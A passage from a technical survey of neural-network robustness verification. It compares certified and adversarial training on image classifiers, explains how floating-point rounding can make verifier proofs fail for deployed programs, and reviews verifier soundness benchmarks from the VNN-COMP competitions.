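QLL's lead was largest on a Fashion-MNIST rule that no clothing item may score higher as footwear than as its own class, and no footwear item may score higher as clothing. Flinkow and colleagues verified this rule for 97.4% of the sampled images after training with QLL at $p = 1$, compared with 31.0% for DL2 and at most 28.4% for STL. The lead was much smaller on photographs of dice. For the rule that a network must not report two opposite faces of a die at once, the best QLL setting reached 82.9% and the best STL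 setting 82.4%. For the stricter rule that it must report exactly one face from each opposite pair, QLL reached 14.7% and STL 10.6%.

The comparison lacks an adversarially trained network, which matters because QLL's loss for class robustness is nearly the loss of adversarial training. With $p = 1$, joining the comparisons between the right class and every class gives

$$\ln \sum_i e^{f_i(x') - f_y(x')} = -\ln p_y(x')$$

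where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the right class. This is exactly the cross-entropy at the attacked point. For the two-input network at $(1, 0.1)$ it is 0.644, the same as the adversarial loss computed earlier. The networks in the table used $p = 5$, which amounts to multiplying the scores by 5 before computing the cross-entropy and dividing the result by 5. The MNIST result may therefore show mainly that a form of adversarial training beats losses that weaken the attack. Even for the clothing rule, ordinary adversarial training would be a natural comparison, since class robustness implies that rule.

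Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge they can't yet explain why QLL does better, and that their experiments don't separate the effect of the loss's range from the effect of the connectives. They also used the same training settings for every logic, so tuning the settings for each one might narrow the gaps.

### Training, verifying and retraining

In practice, people use one formula for both training and verification, and repeat the two until the verifier succeeds. Casadio and colleagues call this the continuous verification cycle. One round might go as follows:

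1. Train the network with the ordinary loss and the translated specification.
2. Attack it with a loss that has no cut-off at zero. If many inputs fail, change the training settings and return to step 1.
3. Run the verifier on the original formula.
4. If it finds counterexamples, add them to the training inputs or give the logical loss more weight, and train again. If it runs out of time, make the network easier to bound, for example with certified training or a smaller architecture.

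Verification takes so long that Casadio and colleagues suggest using attacks as a quicker guide for tuning. In the QLL experiments, verification took about 211 hours of computation and training about 89, even though the networks were tiny. Attacks are a reliable guide only if they are strong. Under an attack using DL2's own loss, 99.8% of the test images satisfied the clothing rule, but only 61.8% did under an attack using QLL's loss, and Marabou verified only 31.0% of its sample.

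The cycle may never end. If the specifications for two overlapping boxes contradict each other, each round of training only moves the violation from one box to the other. Counterexamples that keep returning near the same pair of inputs are a sign of such a contradiction, which is fixed by changing the specification. Even when a solution exists, training on one counterexample may only shift the failure to another point in the same box. Every update also changes the network, so earlier proofs no longer apply and the verifier has to check everything again.

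If the loss and the verifier's query are written separately, they may also express different properties, and training may then improve one that the verifier never checks. Vehicle's developers want its compiler to generate both from the same specification, which would remove this source of error.

Repeatedly retraining the network on the boxes that the verifier checks makes the share of verified boxes a poor estimate of the share for new photographs, so the final share should be measured on a fresh test set.

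## Choosing between certified training and adversarial training

In De Palma's distillation experiments, certified networks learned to imitate adversarially trained ones. These experiments also allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of training, because each student and its teacher have the same architecture, CNN-7, and learned from the same images.

| Data set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
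|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial teacher | 47.18% | 34.17% | 17.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified student | 43.78% | 32.30% | 32.6% |
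| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Adversarial teacher | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | Certified student | 28.17% | 17.87% | 5.6% |

Verifying the teachers takes so long that De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 test images, for at most 600 seconds each. On CIFAR-10 those images seem typical, since the students' certified accuracies on the whole test set are similar, at 64.60% and 35.52%. The first 500 ImageNet64 images aren't typical, perhaps because the images are ordered by class. The student's certified accuracy is 5.6% on them and 13.96% on the whole test set, a difference far too large for sampling error. The last column is therefore useful for comparing a teacher with its own student, but not for comparing data sets.

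### What a certified accuracy of 0.0% means

At 8/255, the verifier could not prove the CIFAR-10 teacher locally robust around any of the 500 images. This shows that the verifier will rarely succeed within 600 seconds. If the 500 images were a random sample, it could prove robustness around less than about 0.6% of new images, with 95% confidence. The result doesn't show that the teacher is vulnerable around the 500 images, or that no proof exists.

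The figures below divide the whole CIFAR-10 test set by what is known about each image. They follow from De Palma's results, using the students' certified accuracy on all 10,000 images and the teachers' on the first 500.

| Network | Wrong without any attack | Wrong after an attack | Undecided | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 11.8% | 15.0% | about 72% | about 1% |
| Student, 2/255 | 18.5% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 64.6% |
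| Teacher, 8/255 | 21.8% | 36.5% | about 42% | about 0% |
| Student, 8/255 | 44.9% | 18.3% | 1.3% | 35.5% |

At 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%, while the teacher's could be anywhere from almost zero to 41.6%. The student is more robust only if AutoAttack missed counterexamples around at least 12% of the images on which the teacher withstood the attack. That seems unlikely, though nobody can rule it out. AutoAttack missed counterexamples around at most 3.5% of the images on which the student withstood the attack, because the verifier proved the student robust on the rest. This is only weak evidence about the teacher, which is a different kind of network, but it suggests that AutoAttack is fairly reliable on networks without gradient masking.

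The teacher is probably somewhat more robust than the student and certainly much more accurate on unaltered images, but only the student's robustness is known.

The comparison may also understate what adversarial training can do. De Palma chose each teacher for the quality of the student it produced, and trained the CIFAR-10 teachers for only 30 epochs. Much larger networks trained on synthetic images reach almost 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. For certified training, a ReLU network may be the wrong choice at this radius. SortNet, which has a built-in Lipschitz constant, reaches 54.84% standard accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy, the latter only 1.2 points below the teacher's accuracy under attack.

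### Why verifiers fail on adversarially trained networks

An adversarial loss depends only on the network's outputs at the attacked points, so minimizing it does little to move the weights toward values that make the network easier to verify. In the two-input network, for example, adversarial training left the weight $w$ unchanged.

The verifier's bounds are loose mainly because of unstable neurons. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) counted unstable neurons during training on CIFAR-10 and on an artificial task whose two classes lie on concentric spheres. The number rose with the perturbation radius and, on the artificial task, as the spheres got closer together. They attribute this to the decision boundary, which has to bend more when it must stay clear of large boxes or pass between classes that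 are close together. A ReLU network's boundary can bend only where a neuron switches between active and inactive, so more bending means more neurons switch near the data.

A verifier can remove the looseness by splitting unstable neurons into cases, but each split can double the number of cases. If it could bound 10,000 cases per second, it would bound six million in 600 seconds, enough to split only 22 neurons in every combination. In practice it can stop splitting a case once the bound for that case is positive, but with loose bounds that happens only after many splits.

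De Palma's teachers fit this account. The verifier proved the TinyImageNet teacher robust on 17.4% of the images at radius 1/255, but the CIFAR-10 teachers on only 1.2% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. The radius can't fully explain this, since the ImageNet64 teacher also has 0.0% at 1/255. Another difference is that the penalty on large weights was ten times as strong for the TinyImageNet teacher as for the ImageNet64 teacher, and smaller weights give tighter bounds. For these two teachers, De Palma also found that the verifier did better with quicker, looser bounds on the hidden neurons, presumably because it then had time to check more cases.

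Adversarial training tightens the bounds a little. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) found that the IBP loss of adversarially trained networks was lower when the training attack took more steps. They attribute this to multi-step attacks making a network closer to linear around each image. But the effect is far too small for IBP to prove robustness. For CNN-7 networks trained with five or ten steps of PGD, IBP certified 0.00% of the test images at every radius they tried.

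### Does certified training reduce robustness to attacks?

De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested the expectation that certified training gives up some standard accuracy to gain robustness. They ran AutoAttack on networks trained adversarially and on networks trained with four older certified methods: IBP, CROWN-IBP, a faster 2021 version of IBP, and COAP, which trains on a tighter relaxation. The table shows their results for a small residual network on CIFAR-10. For certified training, it uses the method with the highest AutoAttack accuracy at each radius.

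| Radius | Standard accuracy, adversarial | Standard accuracy, certified | AutoAttack accuracy, adversarial | AutoAttack accuracy, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83% | 66% | 62.2% | 57.3% |
| 4/255 | 81% | 55% | 49.4% | 41.5% |
| 8/255 | 76% | 46% | 30.2% | 32.7% |

At the two smaller radii, certified training made the network less accurate both on unaltered images and under attack. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that loose bounds are the cause. If the relaxation extends across the decision boundary, the loss penalises errors that no altered image produces. IBP training penalises the two-input network in this way at radius 0.4, even though the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

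The gap was larger with Euclidean balls. At radius 72/255, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 61.4% after adversarial training and 37.0% after COAP, the best certified method.

The title of their paper is too general, though. At 8/255, both CROWN-IBP and the faster version of IBP did slightly better under attack than adversarial training, and on MNIST the faster version of IBP did better at every box radius they tried. At radius 0.4 it scored 89.6%, against 67.9% for adversarial training. Part of the reason may be that an attack used during training is more likely to miss the worst point in a bigger box. De Palma and colleagues point out that these results conflict with the paper's main claim, and that the methods were trained with different schedules and optimisers.

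Their own study asks whether certified training can improve empirical robustness if someone tunes it for that purpose. One of their losses, Exp-IBP, multiplies the adversarial and IBP losses instead of adding them:

$$L_{\text{Exp}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha} \; L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

For the two-input network with $\alpha = 0.5$, the Exp-IBP loss is $\sqrt{0.644 \times 1.103} \approx 0.843$, compared with 0.874 for MTL-IBP, which averages the losses. The difference matters much more in deep networks. Before training, the IBP loss of the 18-layer residual network is more than $10^{10}$ times that of CNN-7. If the adversarial loss were 1 and the IBP loss $10^{10}$, then at $\alpha = 0.01$ the MTL-IBP loss would be about $10^8$ and the Exp-IBP loss about 1.26.

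They also propose ForwAbs, a penalty that takes one run of the network to compute, whereas IBP takes about two. ForwAbs replaces every weight by its absolute value, passes the width of the box through the layers while ignoring the ReLUs, and adds up the widths at the output. For the two-input network at radius 0.4, each neuron gets a width of $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$, so the penalty is 3.2 before weighting. The IBP widths are 1.6 and 1.3.

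In the main test, De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 for 160 epochs. For Exp-IBP and ForwAbs, they generated the training attacks with N-FGSM, the single-step attack with added noise, and tuned both methods for AutoAttack accuracy on held-out images. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM alone | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% |
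| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% |

N-FGSM alone suffers catastrophic overfitting at the larger radii, and both certified penalties prevent it. Exp-IBP beats five-step PGD at all three radii. At 24/255, IBP without any attack beats even ten-step PGD, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. IBP bounds certify 16.56% of the images for that network, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.2 points. At 16/255, the intervals for IBP and ten-step PGD overlap, so there is no clear winner.

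These results show that certified training needn't reduce robustness, but they offer little reason to prefer it as a defence against attacks. At the usual radius of 8/255, ten-step PGD is still best. At 24/255, even the best network fails on five images in six, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that some altered images already mislead people at 8/255. Tuning for AutoAttack alone also lowered standard accuracy considerably, and it left the Exp-IBP network with no images that IBP could certify at 8/255.

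The benefit also depends on the task and the network. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, ten-step PGD reached 6.15%, against 3.78% for IBP and 3.25% for Exp-IBP. On photographs of house numbers at 12/255, adding the MTL-IBP loss to N-FGSM caused catastrophic overfitting that N-FGSM alone had avoided. On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network and settings tuned for 24/255, the certified losses beat five-step PGD at that radius and took less time, but they lost a lot of robustness at 12/255.

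### Two recent claims

**Veriphi.** In June 2026, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, reported that adversarial training makes networks easier to verify on CIFAR-10 than certified training does. At radius 0.006, their verifier proved 67% of 512 images for a PGD-trained network and 1% for an IBP-trained one. They conclude that people should use PGD for complex data sets. If that were right, it would overturn most of the evidence above, but the experiment has serious problems:

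- The two networks trained at different radii, 8/255 (about 0.031) for PGD and 2/255 (about 0.008) for IBP. The test radii went only up to 0.008, a quarter of the PGD network's training radius.
- The IBP network did no better than one with ordinary training, which also had 1% at radius 0.006. Published IBP networks have certified accuracies of about 56% at 2/255, a larger radius. The baseline was therefore far weaker than IBP can be. One possible reason is that the networks were small and not convolutional.
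- At radius 0.001, the reported figure for the PGD network is 94%. Certified accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy, so the network would need at least 94% standard accuracy. The much larger networks on RobustBench for 8/255 average 87.49%. Deshmukh and colleagues don't report standard accuracy, and their figure may count images whose prediction is stable but wrong.
- On MNIST, the verified share for the IBP network rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at radius 0.08. A proof for a large box also covers every smaller box around the same image, so the share should fall. Random samples of 512 images can't explain a difference of 60 points.

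The last problem suggests an error in the verifier, the data or the definition of "verified", so none of the comparisons is reliable. It may still be worth testing the narrower idea that adversarial training at a large radius could make proofs at a much smaller radius easier.

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) claim that their network, HyCAS, narrows the gap between certified and empirical robustness. HyCAS combines 1-Lipschitz convolutions with random filters and random noise in its attention mechanism, and its overall Lipschitz constant is at most 2. They report improving on earlier defences by up to about 7.3% in certified accuracy and 3.1% in empirical robustness, without losing standard accuracy.

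However, the certificates are for Euclidean balls and the attacks are for boxes, so the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack don't bound the same robust accuracy. The two largest gains also come from different data sets, chest X-rays for the certificates and images of skin lesions for the attacks. HyCAS may well improve on earlier defences in each test, but showing that it narrows the gap between the two accuracies would require certificates and attacks for the same perturbation set. Its randomness is another reason for caution, because adaptive attacks have often broken randomised defences.

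### Costs and coverage

Certified training can take more computation than adversarial training, even though each batch often takes less. A rough comparison can be made in units of one forward and backward pass through the network. De Palma's CIFAR-10 teachers needed about 11 units per batch, ten for the attack and one for the update, over 30 epochs. The student at 8/255 used a single-step attack and IBP, which took about four units per batch, but it trained for 260 epochs, so its total was about three times the teacher's. At 2/255 the student's attack had eight steps, and the total was about five times the teacher's. Training on one graphics processor took from about 5 hours on CIFAR-10 to 4 days on ImageNet64.

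Tuning can multiply these compute requirements. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the grid search by Mao and colleagues took up to 250 evaluations. Adversarial training doesn't always need less compute than certified training, since the networks with the highest AutoAttack accuracies are far larger than CNN-7 and train on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

Verification takes extra time that adversarial training normally avoids, because people usually evaluate adversarially trained networks only with attacks. For De Palma's student networks, verifying a test set took from under 8 hours for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to about 12 days for ImageNet64. The teacher network at 8/255 still classifies about 4,160 of the 10,000 images correctly under AutoAttack. If the verifier spent the full 600 seconds on each of these, it would run for almost 29 days and probably prove robustness for very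 few of them.

Adversarial training also scales much better to large networks. Researchers have used it on transformers with 302 million parameters, while most certified training for boxes still uses CNN-7. Interval bounds widen with depth. De Bartolomeis and colleagues left ImageNet out of their 2023 comparison because certified training with relaxations did not scale to it. Certified training can run on the smaller images of ImageNet64, but certified accuracy there has risen only from about 6% with early IBP training to about 14%. Lipschitz networks have reached two billion parameters, but their certificates are for Euclidean balls rather than boxes.

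A proof covers every attack inside the perturbation set, including attacks not yet invented, as long as it also holds for the deployed program's rounded arithmetic. A new attack at 8/255 could therefore lower the student's measured robust accuracy by at most 1.3 points, while there is no useful limit for the teacher.

Neither kind of training gives a guarantee outside the perturbation set. De Palma states that certified accuracy need not carry over to other kinds of alteration, or to the same alterations of images from a different source. An operator who expects fog, rotation or a new camera has to test for those changes separately, whichever network they choose.

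### Decision rules

The evidence supports the following rules for choosing a method:

1. Decide who will use the proof. If a regulator requires one, or if the system will act differently on inputs it can't certify, use certified training. If nobody will use it, adversarial training gives better standard accuracy and usually better robustness against known attacks.
2. Look at the radius. In De Palma's comparison, certified training lowered standard accuracy by 3.4 points on TinyImageNet at 1/255 and by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but by 23 points at 8/255. At the larger radius, try a Lipschitz architecture such as SortNet before giving up on proofs.
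3. If the network is small and has only a few inputs, run a verifier on an ordinary or adversarially trained version first. It may already be provable, in which case certified training would lower accuracy for no benefit.
4. For a larger network, run the same check on 100 randomly chosen images. With a limit of 600 seconds each, this takes at most 17 hours, and it shows whether adversarial training alone leaves enough images provable.
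5. Compare candidates on the same images and for the same perturbation set, and train several versions of each method. When certified training is the choice, Kaulen and colleagues' results favour SABR for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for more proofs.

If a proof is required and no certified network is accurate enough, adversarial training doesn't solve the problem. The remaining options are to narrow the specification, give the network an easier task, or send uncertain cases to a person.

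### A marketplace and a pharmacy

Suppose an online marketplace sorts sellers' photographs into product categories. Most photographs are unaltered, a few sellers try to get items into the wrong category, and these errors are easy to correct. Suppose also that the marketplace's networks perform like De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

Let $q$ be the share of photographs that someone attacks, and $T$ the teacher's unknown true robust accuracy. The two networks then classify the following percentages correctly:

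$$\text{teacher: } 78.16\,(1 - q) + T q, \qquad \text{student: at least } 55.13\,(1 - q) + 35.52\, q$$

Even if every attack on the teacher succeeded ($T = 0$), the student's guaranteed accuracy would exceed the teacher's only if sellers attacked more than about 39% of the photographs. If $T$ is close to the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy of 41.62%, the teacher is better at every $q$. The marketplace should therefore use adversarial training, preferably with a larger network. Transformers with 85 million parameters reach about 95% standard accuracy and 72% AutoAttack accuracy.

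The answer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the pessimistic threshold would fall from 39% to about 0.6%. The student would then be the safer choice for an operator who believes attackers can find counterexamples that AutoAttack misses.

Now suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a camera to confirm the type of a tablet before a machine dispenses it. The concern is sensor noise of up to 2/255 per pixel. The machine dispenses a tablet automatically only if a verifier proves that no such noise would change the prediction. Otherwise, a pharmacist checks the tablet by hand. Certified training is the obvious choice here, because with a network like De Palma's teacher at 2/255, the verifier would prove this for about 1% of the photographs, and the pharmacist would have to check nearly every tablet.

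The pharmacy needs a proof for each tablet in real time, so it can't use branch and bound, which De Palma considers too slow for that. With the original MTL-IBP networks, fast incomplete methods proved 51.35% of CIFAR-10 test images at this radius, which would leave about half of the tablets to the pharmacist. SortNet has a certified accuracy of 56.94% and needs only one run of the network per certificate, but its standard accuracy is 67.72%, compared with about 80% for networks trained with the newer certified losses.

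Neither figure is enough to choose between those two, because the verifier doesn't have the correct label when the machine is running. The danger is that the network misidentifies a tablet but the wrong prediction is provably stable, so the machine dispenses the tablet without a check. Certified accuracy doesn't count these cases, so the pharmacy would have to count them on labelled photographs of its own tablets. It would also have to photograph the same tablet repeatedly to check that the camera's noise stays within 2/255.

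## Checking that the proof holds for the deployed network

A verifier reads a file of weights and usually analyzes the function those weights define in exact real arithmetic. The deployed program computes a slightly different function, because it keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap. A claimed proof can also be wrong because the verifier has a bug.

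### How rounding changes a result

Most networks run in float32, a format that keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal ones. The same rounding effects are easier to see on an imaginary machine that keeps three significant decimal digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. The other two terms are rounded away too, so the result is 100. If it starts with the small numbers, it gets 0.8, then 1, then 101, which is correct.

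A neuron may add thousands of products, and users rarely control the order in which they are added. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and compute them in parallel, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch.

A correct proof about the two-input network can fail to hold on the three-digit machine. At radius 0.4498 around $(1, 0.5)$, the lowest margin is $0.9 - 2 \times 0.4498 = 0.0004$, so the specification is true in exact arithmetic. At $(1, 0.0502)$, the machine rounds the first neuron's output from 1.0502 to 1.05 and the second's from 0.9498 to 0.950. Adding 0.1 to the second gives 1.05, so the two classes tie. The specification requires A to score higher, so the running program violates it at a point that the proof covers. The same can happen in float32, but only if the lowest margin is tens of thousands of times smaller.

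### False proofs in practice

Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained networks adversarially on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness around it, so the lowest margin in the box was close to zero. By making tiny random changes near the point with the lowest margin, they then found images inside the box that the running network misclassified.

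Jia and Rinard repeated this search for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, because each way rounds differently. Nobody had tampered with these networks, and the attacker chose only the inputs. They also constructed a network whose weights made CROWN return wrong results. They consider this threat practical too, since a company might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outsider.

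### Theoretical and practical soundness

To account for their own rounding errors, many verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact output always lies between the two. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this guarantee theoretical soundness. Practical soundness instead requires the bounds to contain every output that the deployed program can produce.

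For example, if a verifier adds the small numbers first in the sum above, every step is exact, so both of its bounds are 101. The program that starts with 100 returns 100, which is outside these bounds. If the verifier instead follows the program's order and rounds outwards at each step, its bounds are 100 and 103, which contain the program's result.

Szász and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Interval arithmetic is practically sound if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order and the same number format. Otherwise, soundness is not guaranteed. When the order can vary, the verifier would need to find the order with the lowest result. Sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and the researchers suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help either, because it would still bound the exact function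 instead of the deployed one.

To test real verifiers, researchers altered a network for handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on the computing environment. The altered versions work normally in some environments and misclassify nearly every input in others. On a graphics processor, one version had 98.11% accuracy when it received ten images at a time and 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

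Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. None detected a network whose behavior depended on the number format. Three other networks depended on the order of addition. Every verifier detected the easiest of these, none detected the hardest, and only the last four listed detected the one in between. The researchers attribute those four successes to luck, such as unusually wide intervals.

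The hardest network behaved normally in all eight environments tested, so a verifier that misses it has overlooked an order of operations that could occur but was not observed. The result for number formats is more worrying because 32-bit and 64-bit programs are both common.

### The risk in ordinary networks

Those networks were built to deceive, and the danger is much smaller for a network that nobody has tampered with. Murray studied this danger using a formally verified Lipschitz certifier, whose certificates are correct for exact arithmetic. He first searched for any false certificates in three ordinary float32 networks and found some at Euclidean radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He then attacked every certified test image at the radii people normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false certificates.

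Rounding can invalidate a Lipschitz certificate only if the errors exceed the spare margin plus the slack from overestimating the network's sensitivity. In ordinary networks, both amounts are usually far larger than the errors. A complete verifier's proofs have no such slack, so only the spare margin protects them. Even then, if rounding shifts margins by a millionth and the images' lowest margins are spread over a range of about 1, roughly one image in a million is at risk. An attacker who can choose the image, as Jia and Rinard did, can search for one that is at risk.

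Shorter number formats increase the risk. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at radii up to 0.009, only about 16 times smaller than the usual radius for CIFAR-10.

He also altered the weights of the three networks so that the rounding errors grew greatly but the results in exact arithmetic hardly changed. The accuracy of the network for handwritten digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, he found an image within the radius that the running network classified differently. For clothing and CIFAR-10, he found 204 and 370 such cases, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. The attack can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher. A buyer could not detect this problem from the accuracy and certified accuracy.

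### Proofs that account for rounding

One remedy is to require a larger margin. Lipschitz certification compares the margin with the most it could lose within the radius, and Murray adds an allowance for rounding. In outline, the condition becomes

$$m(x) > K\epsilon + D$$

where $K$ is the margin's Lipschitz constant and $D$ bounds the effect of rounding at $x$ and at every other point within $\epsilon$. On the three-digit machine, each addition in the two-input network errs by at most 0.005. The scores take three additions, so $D = 0.015$ is enough. With $K = 2$, the certified radius falls from 0.45 to 0.4425.

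A worst-case allowance of this kind can cover every order of addition, because it depends on the number of terms and how large they can get. In the sum of 100 and the three small numbers, the total error from the three additions is at most 1.5 in any order.

Allowing for rounding error lowers certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks Murray tested. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10, but he recovers most of it by comparing the network with a higher-precision run before deployment. Certification still takes milliseconds per input. ERAN, another verifier that accounts for rounding, is more than ten times slower, and its GPU version proved almost nothing in float32 on four of the five image networks. Murray's method has so far been shown only on fully connected networks with ReLU neurons, and it certifies Euclidean balls, not boxes. It also assumes that the hardware follows the usual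 floating-point standard.

Another option is to verify the program's source code, including its arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example of a problem this can reveal in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, $x/(|x| + 1)$, never decreases as $x$ increases. In float32, however, it gives 0.9375 at 15 and about 0.93749994 at 15.0000029. A proof that a network's output never decreases could therefore hold in exact arithmetic but not for the program.

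Manino and colleagues collected 912 verification problems in C, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. On average, the tools solved 11% correctly and gave wrong answers to 3%. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time, and supplying code for the mathematical functions helped only slightly. By comparison, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for a network with 138 million parameters at the 2026 verification competition. However, its proofs don't model the deployed program's rounding, and some of those specifications allow changes to only a few pixels. Manino and colleagues see progress over the years, but source-code verification is not yet an option for an image classifier of useful size.

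Quantised networks avoid much of the problem by computing with whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places. Whole-number addition is exact as long as the result fits the format, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. Jia and Rinard recommend such networks, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to make verification sound in practice, but neither group measured the drawbacks or tested how far the approach scales. Quantisation also changes the weights, so the owner has to measure accuracy and run the verifier again.

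The competition gives a little evidence on an extreme case, traffic-sign networks whose weights are mostly +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 specifications. This is weak evidence of how hard such proofs are, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the specifications. Two of the three networks also contain some real-valued parameters, so those two don't avoid rounding entirely.

An operator can also make the program deterministic by fixing the hardware, library version, number format and batch size. Bound propagation can then follow the program's exact order of operations. This approach needs less new theory than the other remedies, but the verifier has to reproduce every detail of the program, and a software update can invalidate the proof.

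### Testing the verifier

Wrong proofs in the competition are mostly found when one tool reports a proof and another produces a counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, a wrong proof can go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues report that in 2023 Marabou appeared to prove every specification in a set for small vision transformers, but the proofs were unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

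Something similar may have happened in 2026, when the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 specifications in the same set, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT lost no points because no tool found a counterexample. Its answers may be correct, but they need independent confirmation.

SoundnessBench, the set of networks with planted counterexamples, addresses this blind spot. Zhou and colleagues train each network so that the wrong class wins by a small margin at the planted points, and use adversarial training to make it robust everywhere else. This training uses attacks from several recent epochs so that the network stays robust to earlier ones. They then discard any planted counterexample that a stronger attack can find. About half of the original images have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every specification is false. The tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and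 NeuralSAT.

The benchmark version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) contained only false specifications, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. In the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of 60 specifications. A tool that finds a counterexample stops before attempting a false proof, so the benchmark will need better-hidden counterexamples as attacks improve.

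The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes random logical formulas as small ReLU networks. Each formula has 2 to 100 true-or-false variables, and half of the formulas can be satisfied. A network has a counterexample exactly when its formula can be satisfied, so the right answer is known in advance, and the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false claims of a violation. It is also sensitive to rounding, because only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 count, and a slightly wrong bound could exclude them.

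Ladner and colleagues list the penalised results in the main track of the 2026 competition. They count wrong answers together with violation claims that lacked a valid counterexample.

| Verifier | Penalised results | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all on SAT ReLU |
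| ACT | 10 | 7 on generated image changes, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | both on an image generator |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals are a poor way to rank the tools by soundness. Agate is an early prototype, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. That explanation fits the figures for safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark, where Agate had 661 penalised results and the best tools found 662 genuine violations. Most of Agate's penalties were therefore probably for unsupported claims of a violation, not false proofs. The published totals don't show which kind of error led to NeuralSAT's 94 penalised results or α,β-CROWN's one.

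Having few or no penalised results in the competition is weak evidence that a tool's proofs are sound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports a proof if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer states that this method is unsound, yet the tool reported 204 proofs and had only two penalised results.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding makes it harder to check a counterexample by running the network when the result is near a tie. Earlier competitions allowed a submitted point to miss the conditions by a small tolerance, which changed the specification being checked. At radius 0.44998, the two-input network's lowest margin is 0.00004, so the original specification is true and a verifier can prove it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the point $(1, 0.05002)$ would still have counted as a violation. One tool could therefore correctly prove the original specification while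 another correctly refuted the version with the tolerance.

In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy its conditions exactly. They then ran the network on it in a fixed software environment and sorted the result as follows:

- If the computed outputs violate the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and a tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the outputs come within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that submitted the point gets full credit, but the result can't be used against a tool that reported a proof.
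- If the outputs miss by more than that, the submission is wrong.

Two contradictory answers can still both earn points near a tie, but the near miss no longer counts as evidence against the proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference program also rounds, and a different program could give a different result for a borderline input. Someone deploying a network should therefore run the deployed program.

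### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also write down its reasoning so that a separate program can check it. For the two-input network at radius 0.4, a complete proof fits in two lines:

- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the margin is $2x_2 - 0.1$, which is at least $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$.
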